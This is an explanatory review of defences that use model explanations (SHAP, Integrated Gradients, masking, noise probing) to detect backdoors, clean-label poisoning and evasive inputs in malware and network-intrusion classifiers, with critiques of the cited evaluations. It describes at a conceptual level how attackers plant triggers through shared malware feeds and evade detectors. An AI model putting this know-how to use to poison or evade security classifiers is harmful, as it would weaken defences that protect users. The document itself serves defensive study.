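# Using model explanations to detect backdoors, poisoned data and evasive inputs in security classifiers

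## Security classifiers, attacks on them and feature attributions

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies files or network traffic as harmless or malicious. Antivirus products use these models to block malicious programs before they run, and intrusion detection systems use them to monitor network traffic. Malware writers can cause the models to make mistakes by disguising a malicious file or by tampering with the examples used for training. Some defences look for signs of both attacks in the model's explanations, which are scores for how much each property of an input contributed to the decision. A defence that detects these attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

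### From a file to a score

A malware classifier usually works on a fixed set of numerical features that other software extracts from the file. Static analysis extracts them without running the file, while dynamic analysis runs the file in a virtual machine and records what it does. Most of the research on attacks and defences described here concerns static analysis, which is fast enough to block a program before it starts.

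The usual test bed is EMBER, a public dataset and feature format for Windows programs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists features such as the file's size, the number of functions it imports, whether it has a digital signature, various header fields and a histogram of its byte values. The newest version, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), turns each file into 2,568 numbers, which include details of the signing certificates and 88 features for errors and warnings raised when the file is parsed. These warnings are informative because malware authors often "pack" a program, compressing or encrypting it to hide its code, and packed files may not parse cleanly.

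The classifier then turns the list into one score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Joyce and colleagues compute the score with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. Intrusion detection works the same way on network traffic. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses traffic that other researchers recorded on a test network of 105 internet-connected devices. Each network flow, roughly one exchange between two machines, becomes a feature vector, and a neural network labels it benign or malicious.

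Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that training a malware classifier takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, old versions and the output of many compilers. Security companies therefore take samples from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit files.

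VirusTotal, one of these platforms, runs about 70 antivirus products on each submission. Joyce and colleagues built their dataset from files that first appeared there between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days later, and malicious if five or more products with no known business ties to each other did. They discarded all other files.

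The arrangement has not changed much since Severi and colleagues warned about it. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) still describes outside feeds as a place where attackers can inject samples. It adds that companies cannot stop taking new samples, because malware keeps changing (concept drift) and a classifier gets worse if nobody retrains it. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on mutated copies of a single ransomware program that someone submitted to VirusTotal. Some of the copies would not run, yet they still counted as members of the same ransomware family. The entry is evidence that manufactured samples reached a real feed, but it does not show that they damaged a model.

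### Evasive inputs, poisoning and backdoors

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker must control. An evasive input, or adversarial example, is used after deployment. The attacker alters a file or traffic until the model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. This usually gets only that one input past the model. Real evasion can be technically simple. In a study of a commercial phishing detector that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that had left the model uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images and had not run any optimisation.

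In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the training samples and so changes the model itself. The aim may be to make the model perform worse overall or to make it misclassify a few chosen targets.

In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some training samples so that the model learns to associate it with one class. The trigger, which some papers call a watermark, is a particular pattern of features and values. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to malware. NIST notes that this is the only kind of attack in the literature that needs control over both training data and test data. In return, the attacker can use one trigger to get many different malicious files past the classifier.

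Backdoors are also hard to notice, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Utomo and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of a training set of 120,000 EMBER files, varying only the trigger's values and how they chose the files to carry it. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed between 97.6 and 98.0 percent across the resulting models, even though the share of triggered malware that evaded detection ranged from 6 to 99 percent.

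These figures, like many others in the field, come from attacks in feature space. Utomo and colleagues edited the numbers the classifier sees, but did not rebuild any programs. They limited their edits to 17 features that an attacker could plausibly change. An attack that succeeds in feature space may still fail in problem space, which consists of real files and traffic, because the altered program has to run and still do its job.

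### Why attackers keep the labels clean

Attackers who submit files to a shared malware feed do not choose the labels. The platform's antivirus engines do, and enough of them will recognise known malware to prevent an attacker from adding a trigger to it and having it labelled harmless. Severi and colleagues concluded that backdoor attacks on this kind of pipeline more or less have to be clean-label attacks, in which the attacker plants only samples whose labels are correct. The attacker puts the trigger in harmless files, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. NIST also uses malware feeds to explain clean-label attacks, and adds that they typically need more poisoned samples than attacks with false labels.

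Reviewing the labels does not help the defender, because every label is correct. Any evidence must be in the features or in how the model uses them.

Attackers can influence the engines' labels, though. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) got antivirus engines to label harmless Android apps as malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports successful poisoning through labels from Microsoft Defender and from a pool of 13 engines. A clean-label attacker is therefore a sensible standard assumption for these feeds, but probably not the worst case.

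### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it moved the model's decision and in which direction. In malware work, a positive score conventionally means the feature moved the decision towards "malicious", and a negative score means it moved the decision towards "harmless". Each score is relative to a baseline, a reference point that represents the absence of information.

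The most common way to compute the scores borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to features under the name SHAP. Start from the baseline and reveal the features one at a time, in some order. Credit each feature with the change in the score at the moment it appears. Then average its credits over all possible orders. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

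φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

A toy classifier has two features, "unsigned" and "packed". It scores a file 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with "unsigned" alone, 0.40 with "packed" alone and 0.90 with both.

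| Order | Credit to "unsigned" | Credit to "packed" |
|---|---|---|
| "unsigned" first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| "packed" first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two values sum to 0.80, which is the file's score of 0.90 minus the baseline of 0.10. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the output and the baseline. People often call this property additivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the stricter names efficiency and completeness, because in game theory "additivity" means that the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

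Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, far below EMBER's 2,568. SHAP is therefore a family of methods. Most approximate the values by sampling or by using the structure of a neural network, but TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly for tree models such as LightGBM.

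Integrated Gradients takes another route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and add up the model's gradient, its sensitivity to each feature, along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. These scores also sum to F(x) − F(x′). The method needs usable gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Applying it to the toy classifier requires defining scores for feature values between "absent" (0) and "present" (1). With the smooth function 0.10 + 0.20u + 0.30p + 0.30up, where u is "unsigned" and p is "packed", Integrated Gradients gives 0.35 for "unsigned" and 0.45 for "packed", the same as the Shapley values.

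The methods agree in this example but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where the model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Attributions depend just as much on the baseline. If the toy file's baseline is a file that is already packed, with a score of 0.40, then "unsigned" receives 0.50 and "packed" receives nothing. This attribution and the original one are both valid because they compare the file with different baselines. The differences between methods are large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

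This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know the true reason for a decision than for a detector, which can use one method and one baseline throughout and only has to check whether a given list of scores looks like the others.

### From explanations to detection

The defences assume that a manipulated sample may get its label for unusual reasons. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to the unsigned, packed file and its score drops from 0.90 to 0.10. The attributions now have to sum to zero, so if "unsigned" and "packed" keep their scores of 0.35 and 0.45, the trigger's attribution must be −0.80. An ordinary harmless file might also score 0.10, but with only small attributions. A defender can't tell the two files apart from their verdicts, but can see from the attributions that a single odd feature has cancelled strong evidence of malware in the manipulated one.

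Sharma and colleagues apply this idea to evasive network traffic, where a manipulated input can resemble clean ones in its features but still produce abnormal attributions. They pass the attribution vector, called an attribution signature when used this way, to a second model that predicts whether the input was manipulated. This check runs on inputs as they arrive. A defender can also examine the training set before the next round of training, looking for groups of samples that share suspicious values on the features that matter most to the model. A third option is to search the finished model for a small pattern that flips its decision on many different inputs.

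No theorem guarantees that attributions will expose an attack. Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not their distribution, so an attacker may be able to spread the −0.80 thinly over many features. Harmless but unusual software may also get its verdict for unusual reasons, without any tampering. Attackers can also use explanations or manipulate them. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to design their backdoors, and Sarpong and Commey review work in which small changes to an input rearranged its attributions while hardly changing the prediction. A convincing test therefore has to include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it.

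### Measuring detection

The true positive rate is the share of bad samples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good samples that it flags. "Bad" means malware for a malware classifier but manipulated samples for a manipulation detector, so unmanipulated malware counts as good for the latter.

The detection rate and the false positive rate rise and fall together as the threshold changes, so neither is very informative without the other. The benchmark classifier of Joyce and colleagues detects 94.48 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent. On their test set of 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms and miss nearly 17,000 malicious files. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses of malware detection require a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.

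AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a random malicious sample above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same classifier reaches 0.995. Joyce and colleagues also tested it on 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. The AUC was still 0.954, but they warn that even this figure overstates the model's performance, because harmless files vastly outnumbered malicious ones in that test.

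Attack success rate is the share of attack samples that the model misclassifies. For backdoors, Utomo and colleagues use a strict version that counts only triggered malware that a clean model detects and the backdoored model misses. This excludes files that would have evaded detection anyway. When a defence is used alongside the model, an attack sample succeeds only if it evades both.

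## Flagging evasive inputs whose attributions look abnormal

A defender can use attribution signatures to detect evasive inputs only if they know what ordinary signatures look like. Several detectors learn this from examples. One, built for network traffic, missed fewer than 1 percent of evasive inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of clean ones. This result is weaker than it looks, mainly because the test may not have included any ordinary harmless traffic.

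### Learning a normal pattern

The defender runs the classifier on unmanipulated samples, computes an attribution vector for each, and trains a second model to capture what these vectors have in common. For each new input, the defender computes the attributions in the same way and measures how far they are from the learned pattern. The detector flags the input if the distance is above a threshold.

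The second model is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds vectors well when they resemble its training data and badly when they don't, so the rebuilding error can serve as the distance. For example, the toy malware classifier from the previous section might have a third feature that ordinary files barely use. A typical malicious file has attributions of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.00. An attacker changes the third feature, and the attributions become 0.35, 0.45 and −0.80. An autoencoder trained only on vectors whose third attribution is near zero might rebuild this vector as 0.35, 0.45 and 0.00, for a squared error of 0.64. An unmanipulated file with attributions of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.02, rebuilt as 0.33, 0.47 and 0.00, has an error of 0.0022.

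Defenders usually set the threshold using clean samples held out of training. If they choose the 99th percentile of the errors on those samples, the false positive rate should be about 1 percent as long as new traffic resembles them. This procedure doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch, because it uses no attack samples.

To train a supervised detector, the defender attacks the classifier, computes signatures for both the clean and the evasive inputs, and trains the second model to tell them apart. The detector can learn the distortions that known attacks cause, but it may miss attacks that work in another way. A detector trained only on clean data needs no attack examples and could catch a new attack, but it also flags anything else unusual, such as a device that has just joined the network.

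Both kinds of detector depend on how the defender computes the attributions. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 pairs of configurations, each a classifier combined with an explanation method, on each of four intrusion datasets. The average rank correlation between two configurations was only 0.26 to 0.31. A defender who changes the explanation method or its baseline therefore has to retrain the detector.

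Some methods, such as LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to random variations of the input, also give different answers on different runs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues looked at six cases in which standard LIME had picked the same top features every time. When they changed the sampling so that the variations obeyed network protocol rules, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. A detector built on such scores would have to tolerate a lot of noise. The SHAP and Integrated Gradients configurations in the same study gave identical top features on every run.

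Speed matters too, because the detector has to compute a new attribution for every input. The fastest of the protocol-aware methods took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, while the SHAP versions took between a quarter of a second and two seconds.

### The standard test attacks

Most of the tests below use one or more of three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single change of fixed size to nearly every feature, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind while keeping the total change within a limit. DeepFool searches for roughly the smallest change that changes the predicted class.

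All three require access to the classifier's gradients. They also treat the input as a list of numbers that can change freely, which suits images much better than network traffic.

### Origins in image recognition

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) introduced the SHAP signature in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They worked with image classifiers and attributed each decision to the neurons in the second-to-last layer instead of to pixels, because those neurons represent higher-level features. They computed one SHAP value per neuron for each class, so a network with 64 such neurons and ten classes produced a signature of 640 numbers.

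They expected this to work because image classifiers rely on two kinds of features. Some, such as a car's wheels, are hard to alter without visibly changing the picture. Others are faint patterns that predict the class well but change under tiny alterations, and attacks mostly exploit these. In one of their examples, an attack caused a picture of a car to be classified as a cat, and the picture kept part of the usual car signature while gaining part of the usual cat signature.

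Fidel and colleagues trained a supervised detector for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, on 19,463 normal signatures and 10,134 signatures of attacked images. It reached an AUC of 0.966, and a second detector reached 0.967 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The scores hardly changed (0.965 and 0.973) when they tested each attack on a detector that had not trained on it. But this was a mild test of new attacks, because they left out one combination of algorithm and distance measure at a time, so similar attacks could remain in the training data. They left attacks aimed at the detector itself to future work.

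Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, reduced the signature to a single number. They masked one feature of the image at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class c fell:

φᵢ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x₍ᵢ₎)_c

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with feature i masked. These scores were more spread out in attacked images than in natural ones. Yang and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles, and flagged images whose spread exceeded a threshold. They suggested that attacks tend to push an image into a region where the classifier's decision is unstable.

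This simple version had trouble with attacks that made the classifier highly confident in the wrong answer. The full method, ML-LOO, therefore repeats the calculation for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remain, and combines the results with a logistic regression. Fitting the regression took 1,000 attacked images for each attack, along with the 1,000 originals, so ML-LOO is a supervised detector.

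ML-LOO's results show that a detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at low false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, with a standard network, it had an AUC of 0.997 against FGSM and caught 82 percent of attacked images at a false positive rate of 1 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and with a different network, its AUC against FGSM was still 0.974, but at the same false positive rate it caught only 31 percent of FGSM images and 21 percent of PGD images.

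### An autoencoder for device traffic

Sharma and colleagues applied SHAP signatures to intrusion detection and removed the need for attack examples. They used part of their device-traffic dataset, CIC-IoT2023, and merged all its attack types into one malicious class. They computed attributions for the classifier's 39 input features with a fast SHAP method for neural networks, using a sample of clean training data as the baseline.

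The detector is an autoencoder trained on the signatures of clean samples. If z is the signature of a new input x and A(z) is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild it, the score is the squared reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖z − A(z)‖² = Σⱼ (zⱼ − A(z)ⱼ)²

The detector flags x when s(x) exceeds 0.02, the 99th percentile of errors on clean validation data. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 clean samples and 10,000 evasive samples from each attack, and ran a second model on the same samples for comparison.

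| Errors per 10,000 samples | SHAP autoencoder | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM samples missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD samples missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool samples missed | 96 | 3,351 |

The AUC was at least 0.9986 for every attack. There were 45 false positives, fewer than the roughly 100 expected from a 99th-percentile threshold. DeepFool caused the most misses, which makes sense because it searches for the smallest change to the input.

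The comparison with the second model is hard to interpret because the paper describes that model in two incompatible ways. It says the model was trained on FGSM examples, a standard defence known as adversarial training, but it also says both models are autoencoders trained only on clean data.

Sharma and colleagues also ranked the features by their attributions, before and after each attack. Some moved a long way:

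| Feature | Rank in clean data | Rank under FGSM | Rank under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between packets | 33 | 2 | 4 |
| Total size | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Average packet size | 22 | 6 | 11 |
| Telnet protocol | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| Acknowledgement flag | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| "Number" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These shifts may explain why the detector works. The time between packets has almost no attribution in clean data, but under FGSM it has the second-largest. An autoencoder trained only on tiny values for that feature will reconstruct the vector badly. Sharma and colleagues conclude from the last row that the "Number" feature is robust to manipulation. However, the published values seem to be rescaled to make the largest always 1, so the row shows only that "Number" still had the largest attribution.

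In this analysis, the attribution values for DeepFool are identical to those for FGSM on all 39 features, to the last printed digit, which should not happen with two attacks that work so differently. The detector missed 52 samples from one attack and 96 from the other, so it probably saw two different sets of samples and the mistake is in the attribution table. Readers cannot tell which attack the repeated values belong to. The separate PGD column still supports the general finding, since the time between packets rises from 33rd to 4th there.

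### Was harmless traffic in the test?

A more serious problem is that Sharma and colleagues do not make clear what their clean samples contain. In the formal description of their method, they compute signatures for malicious flows and feed those to the autoencoder. Elsewhere they write only of "clean" data, which in this field means unaltered data and can include both attacks and harmless traffic. They never give the mix of benign and malicious flows among the 10,000 clean test samples.

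If the clean samples were all malicious, the task was much easier than detecting evasive inputs on a real network. When the classifier correctly detects an unaltered malicious flow, its output is high, so the flow's SHAP values have a high total. After a successful evasion attack, both the output and the total are low. A detector could therefore separate the two groups very well using only the change in the classifier's output from malicious to benign.

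The detector matters most on traffic the classifier calls benign, because the classifier already raises an alarm on everything it calls malicious. That traffic includes ordinary harmless flows, and a detector that has only seen the signatures of recognised attacks might flag many of them. If Sharma and colleagues left out benign flows, the 45 false positives don't measure how often the system would disturb legitimate users. They may well have included them, and reporting the false positive rate separately for benign and malicious flows would settle the question. Even a true rate of 0.45 percent could mean a great many false alarms on a busy network where almost all traffic is harmless.

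The data split could also have helped the detector. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of intrusion models on the same dataset, warns that random splits leak information because neighbouring flows from one recording are nearly duplicates. It instead trains on the earlier part of each recording and tests on the later part. Sharma and colleagues kept separate training and test sets but did not describe how they divided the flows. If they split them randomly, many clean test signatures would closely resemble ones the autoencoder had already learned to rebuild.

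### How demanding were the attacks?

The attacker in this experiment has full knowledge of the classifier but doesn't know about the detector. All three attacks used the classifier's gradients to change its verdict, and none tried to keep the reconstruction error below 0.02. In 2019, Yang and colleagues warned about this weakness in a detector that ran a second neural network over attributions, because an attacker can try to fool both networks at once. The low miss rates therefore apply only to attackers who are unaware of the defence.

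It is hard to judge how strong even these attacks were, because Sharma and colleagues do not report how large a change they allowed or how many of the 30,000 altered samples fooled the classifier. Larger changes are generally easier to detect. Their "attack success rate" is the share of altered samples that the detector missed, and some of those samples may never have been a threat because the classifier would still have caught them.

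The attacks also modified inputs in feature space, and the only stated restriction was on the size of the changes. This may have made detection easier. FGSM alters nearly every feature, including ones that hardly vary in ordinary traffic. The indicator for IRC, an old chat protocol, rose from 38th to 20th place under both FGSM and PGD. Such attributions may simply reflect feature values that never occur in real traffic, which a basic check of the features might detect just as well.

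El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran attacks that altered flows, then corrected the flows to obey some rules. For example, a maximum could not be below the mean, and TCP flags could appear only in TCP traffic. At one typical attack strength, the correction cut FGSM's success rate from 63.7 to 51.5 percent and PGD's from 74.6 to 58.8 percent. The attributions of the corrected flows differed considerably from those of the originals. On a scale where 1 means that the attributions kept the same direction, the most stable method averaged 0.452 across attack strengths. This supports the basic idea behind signature detectors under more realistic conditions, although the researchers did not build a detector or use attacks that followed the rules from the start.

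Packet timing, the feature that moved the most in Sharma and colleagues' results, is particularly hard to manipulate in practice. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, altered only packet timing and saved the result as a real traffic recording. Saving it this way undid much of the change, because recordings store times in whole microseconds and time has to move forward from one packet to the next. The intrusion detector gave the altered traffic almost the same score as the original attack, so the traffic no longer evaded detection very well.

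### Detection without attributions

For comparison, Bunzel and Siwakoti detected altered traffic without computing any attributions. One of their detectors is an autoencoder trained on the packet timings of clean traffic. Like Sharma and colleagues' detector, it uses the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean traffic as its threshold. It caught 98.6 percent of 1,342 altered traffic windows and wrongly flagged one of 1,342 clean ones.

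The two studies used different data and attacks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Bunzel and Siwakoti also had the advantage of knowing that the attack changed only timings, and they built their detector around those. They assumed the attacker did not know about the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields might evade it. Still, their result makes it unclear how much attributions add. Sharma and colleagues could have tested this on their own data by training the same autoencoder on the 39 raw features, but they report no such test.

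Averages can also hide weak spots in these detectors. A second detector by Bunzel and Siwakoti checks whether an autoencoder's errors are concentrated in the timing fields. It caught 99.7 percent of altered windows overall, but only 28 and 24 percent for two kinds of scan involving one smart light bulb.

A detector can also examine the computation inside the classifier. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) builds a graph of the neurons that respond strongly to an input and their connections to neurons in the next layer. The graph's nodes are activations, and its links carry the classifier's weights. A separate graph neural network then labels the input as normal or manipulated. The graph keeps the intermediate steps, whereas attributions only summarize how the features affected the output. The detector is supervised, so its training data must include graphs of attacked inputs.

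NeuroTrace is one of the few systems of this kind with results on malware. Ben Hmida and Khan tested it on two neural malware classifiers, one that uses EMBER's static features (94.56 percent accurate) and one that uses records of what programs did when they ran (95.48 percent accurate). For both classifiers, NeuroTrace separated normal from manipulated inputs with 100 percent accuracy and an AUC of 1.

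However, each malware result comes from a single feature-space attack, and the detector had trained on examples of that same attack. The perfect scores may only mean that the attack is easy to recognize. Ben Hmida and Khan also call for caution, presenting the malware results as evidence that the approach works outside image recognition, but as narrower than their image tests.

The image tests covered six attacks. Detectors trained and tested on the same attack were 96.75 to 99 percent accurate. In a more informative experiment, Ben Hmida and Khan trained a detector on attacks that use the classifier's internals and tested it on attacks that only observe its outputs, then did the reverse. Accuracy was 96.67 to 100 percent. This is better evidence of generalisation than any of the malware results, but the percentages could come from as few as 30 clean and 30 attacked images per test. The attacks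 could also change each pixel by up to 30 percent of its full range, which Ben Hmida and Khan describe as relatively strong. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

Running NeuroTrace on every incoming file may not be practical. Ben Hmida and Khan say in one place that extracting a graph from the EMBER classifier takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but they report a measured average of 24.64 seconds and 6.15 megabytes per graph. At the slower speed, one machine processing files one at a time would handle about 3,500 a day. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend the system mainly for offline audits and investigations after an incident.

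### Measuring drift from a clean copy

The least favorable results come from Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*. They trained two common types of recurrent neural network, LSTM and GRU, which read traffic as a sequence. Each input was a window of five consecutive flows from TON_IoT, a public dataset with normal traffic and nine kinds of attack. Both networks classified about 96 percent of the clean windows correctly. That figure may be somewhat inflated because overlapping windows were randomly split into training and test sets, so a test window could share four of its five flows with a training window.

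The FGSM attack cut the LSTM's accuracy to 61 percent and the GRU's to 51 percent. PGD at the same strength, tested on a smaller sample, cut them to 33 and 35 percent.

To detect the attacks, Maseno and colleagues compared the SHAP values of each altered input x′ with those of its unaltered original x. They called the average difference over all F features the explanation drift:

D(x) = (1/F) Σᵢ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)|

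Another measure is overlap, the number of most important features that the two explanations share. The simplest detector raises an alarm if the drift is high or the overlap is low. A second version feeds six measures of this kind into a logistic regression.

In a first test with 100 pairs of inputs, the simple rule had an AUC of 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU. The logistic regression raised these to 0.88 and 0.87. Maseno and colleagues then tried the simple rule on 2,000 samples with a faster SHAP method, and its AUC fell to 0.70 and 0.73. It caught 72 and 71 percent of the samples that counted as adversarial, with false positive rates of 15 and 14 percent, about 30 times the rate that Sharma and colleagues report. Maseno and colleagues therefore recommend drift as an extra signal for analysts, not as a defence on its own.

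Even these modest results do not carry over to a working network, because calculating drift requires the original version of the altered input. A defender who receives a suspicious flow has only the altered version the attacker sent.

The labels are a further problem. In the 100-pair test, a sample counted as adversarial if the attack changed the classifier's prediction and as normal if it did not, so the "normal" samples had also been through the attack. The larger test seems to have used the same rule. Its published accuracy, detection rate and false positive rate imply that about 37 percent of the LSTM samples and 47 percent of the GRU samples counted as adversarial, which matches the rates at which FGSM changed the two networks' predictions. The experiment therefore measures whether attributions move further when an attack succeeds than when it fails, not how well drift separates manipulated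 traffic from untouched traffic.

A defender who lacks the original version of a suspicious input can instead compare the input with new variants of it. A detector called PASA makes these variants by adding random noise.

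## Probing an input by hiding features or adding noise

Some detectors make a small change to a suspicious input and observe how the classifier responds. They may hide the features that most influenced the decision and check whether the label changes, or add random noise and measure how much the scores and attributions change. PASA, which adds noise, separated evasive network flows from clean ones almost perfectly. It did much worse in an image test where its own designers tried to evade it.

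### Hiding the most influential features

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) proposed a masking test for image classifiers. They assumed that an evasive image can look almost identical to the original yet get a different label because a few features have very high attributions. Hiding those features should therefore undo the attack, while an ordinary image should keep its label under the same test because more of the image supports it.

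The test uses Integrated Gradients to rank the features that support the predicted label. It resets the top-ranked features to their baseline values, which for an image usually means turning pixels black, and runs the classifier again. It repeats this with more features hidden each time until the label changes. An input is suspicious if its label changes after only a few features are hidden.

In the toy malware classifier, the attacker's extra feature has an attribution of −0.80 and lowers a file's score from 0.90 to 0.10. Resetting that feature brings the score back to 0.90 and changes the verdict from harmless to malicious. Most harmless files' scores don't depend on a single feature, so hiding the strongest one changes them little.

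Jha and colleagues measured how often masking changed the label:

| | MNIST, top 20% hidden | ImageNet, top 0.4% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that raises the classifier's raw score for a wrong class. Masking clearly affects evasive images more than clean ones, but the first row, which is effectively the false positive rate, is very high. Hiding fewer pixels lowers this rate only somewhat, as 18 percent of clean ImageNet images still changed label with the top 0.1 percent of pixels hidden.

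The test worked best on adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that an attacker can print and place in a scene. Hiding 0.4 percent of the pixels changed the label of at least 98 percent of the images on which a patch had fooled the classifier. Most of the high-attribution pixels were inside the patch, so the premise holds well for this kind of attack.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the feature's distance from its baseline value, so a feature at its baseline always has an attribution of zero. This creates a blind spot, because an attacker can remove a telltale feature by setting it to the baseline, and the test then has no feature to hide.

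Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and the attribution check at once, and that existing attacks fail to do so. However, none of the attacks they tested was designed to fool the attribution check.

### Are evasive inputs fragile in only a few places?

More recent work on text suggests that the fragility is more widespread than this premise implies. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked 20 words of a text, one at a time, and measured how far each masking moved the model's internal representation of the text. The representation moved 1.93 times as far for attacked texts as for clean ones when they masked the most influential words, and 1.88 times as far when they masked random words. The two ratios are close, perhaps partly because 20 random words from a short text often include some that the attacker changed.

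Detection was still more accurate with influential words than with random ones, averaging 89 percent against 78 percent over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. But the detector needs labelled examples of attacks, and it doesn't always generalise to other attacks. After training on an attack that misspells words, its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 0.94 on the same attack but 0.65 on one that substitutes whole words. Tuck and Verma don't report testing the detector against an adaptive attack.

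An explanation's ranking of features may be unreliable on network traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether LIME identified features they had perturbed. The standard version ranked the perturbed feature first in 6.4 percent of cases and in the top three in 20 percent. For a version that followed network protocol rules, the figures were 15.2 and 38.4 percent. A masking test that used either version's ranking would often hide the wrong features.

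Masking can also create flows that could never exist. If a detector sets a flow's largest packet size to zero but leaves the average unchanged, the maximum is smaller than the average. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call an explanation method domain-blind if its output can depend on how the model treats such impossible inputs. Such a method may explain two classifiers differently even if they agree on every valid flow. Similarly, a label may change under masking only because the classifier behaves strangely on impossible flows.

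Random masking can provide a mathematical guarantee if the classifier is built around it. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) covers classifiers that label many randomly masked copies of an input and combine the results. It guarantees, with 99 percent confidence in the main experiments, that the explanation will list at least a certain number of the features an attacker changed. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more features. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the experiments used 10,000 copies of each text with 80 percent of the features hidden. Every input has some features that matter most, so listing them does not by itself show that an attack took place.

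### How PASA works

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, disturb the whole input with random noise instead of hiding selected features. PASA handles each input x in four steps:

1. Run the classifier and record its raw scores, Z(x), one per class. These are the scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities. Compute the Integrated Gradients attributions, IG(x).
2. Add a small random amount to every feature. Call the noise η. Its typical size is a fixed fraction of the range of values in the input.
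3. Compute the raw scores and attributions again for the noisy copy, x + η.
4. Add up the absolute changes in each, and compare the two totals with thresholds.

The two totals are the prediction sensitivity, δ₁, and the attribution sensitivity, δ₂:

δ₁ = Σₖ |Zₖ(x + η) − Zₖ(x)|

δ₂ = Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x + η) − IGᵢ(x)|

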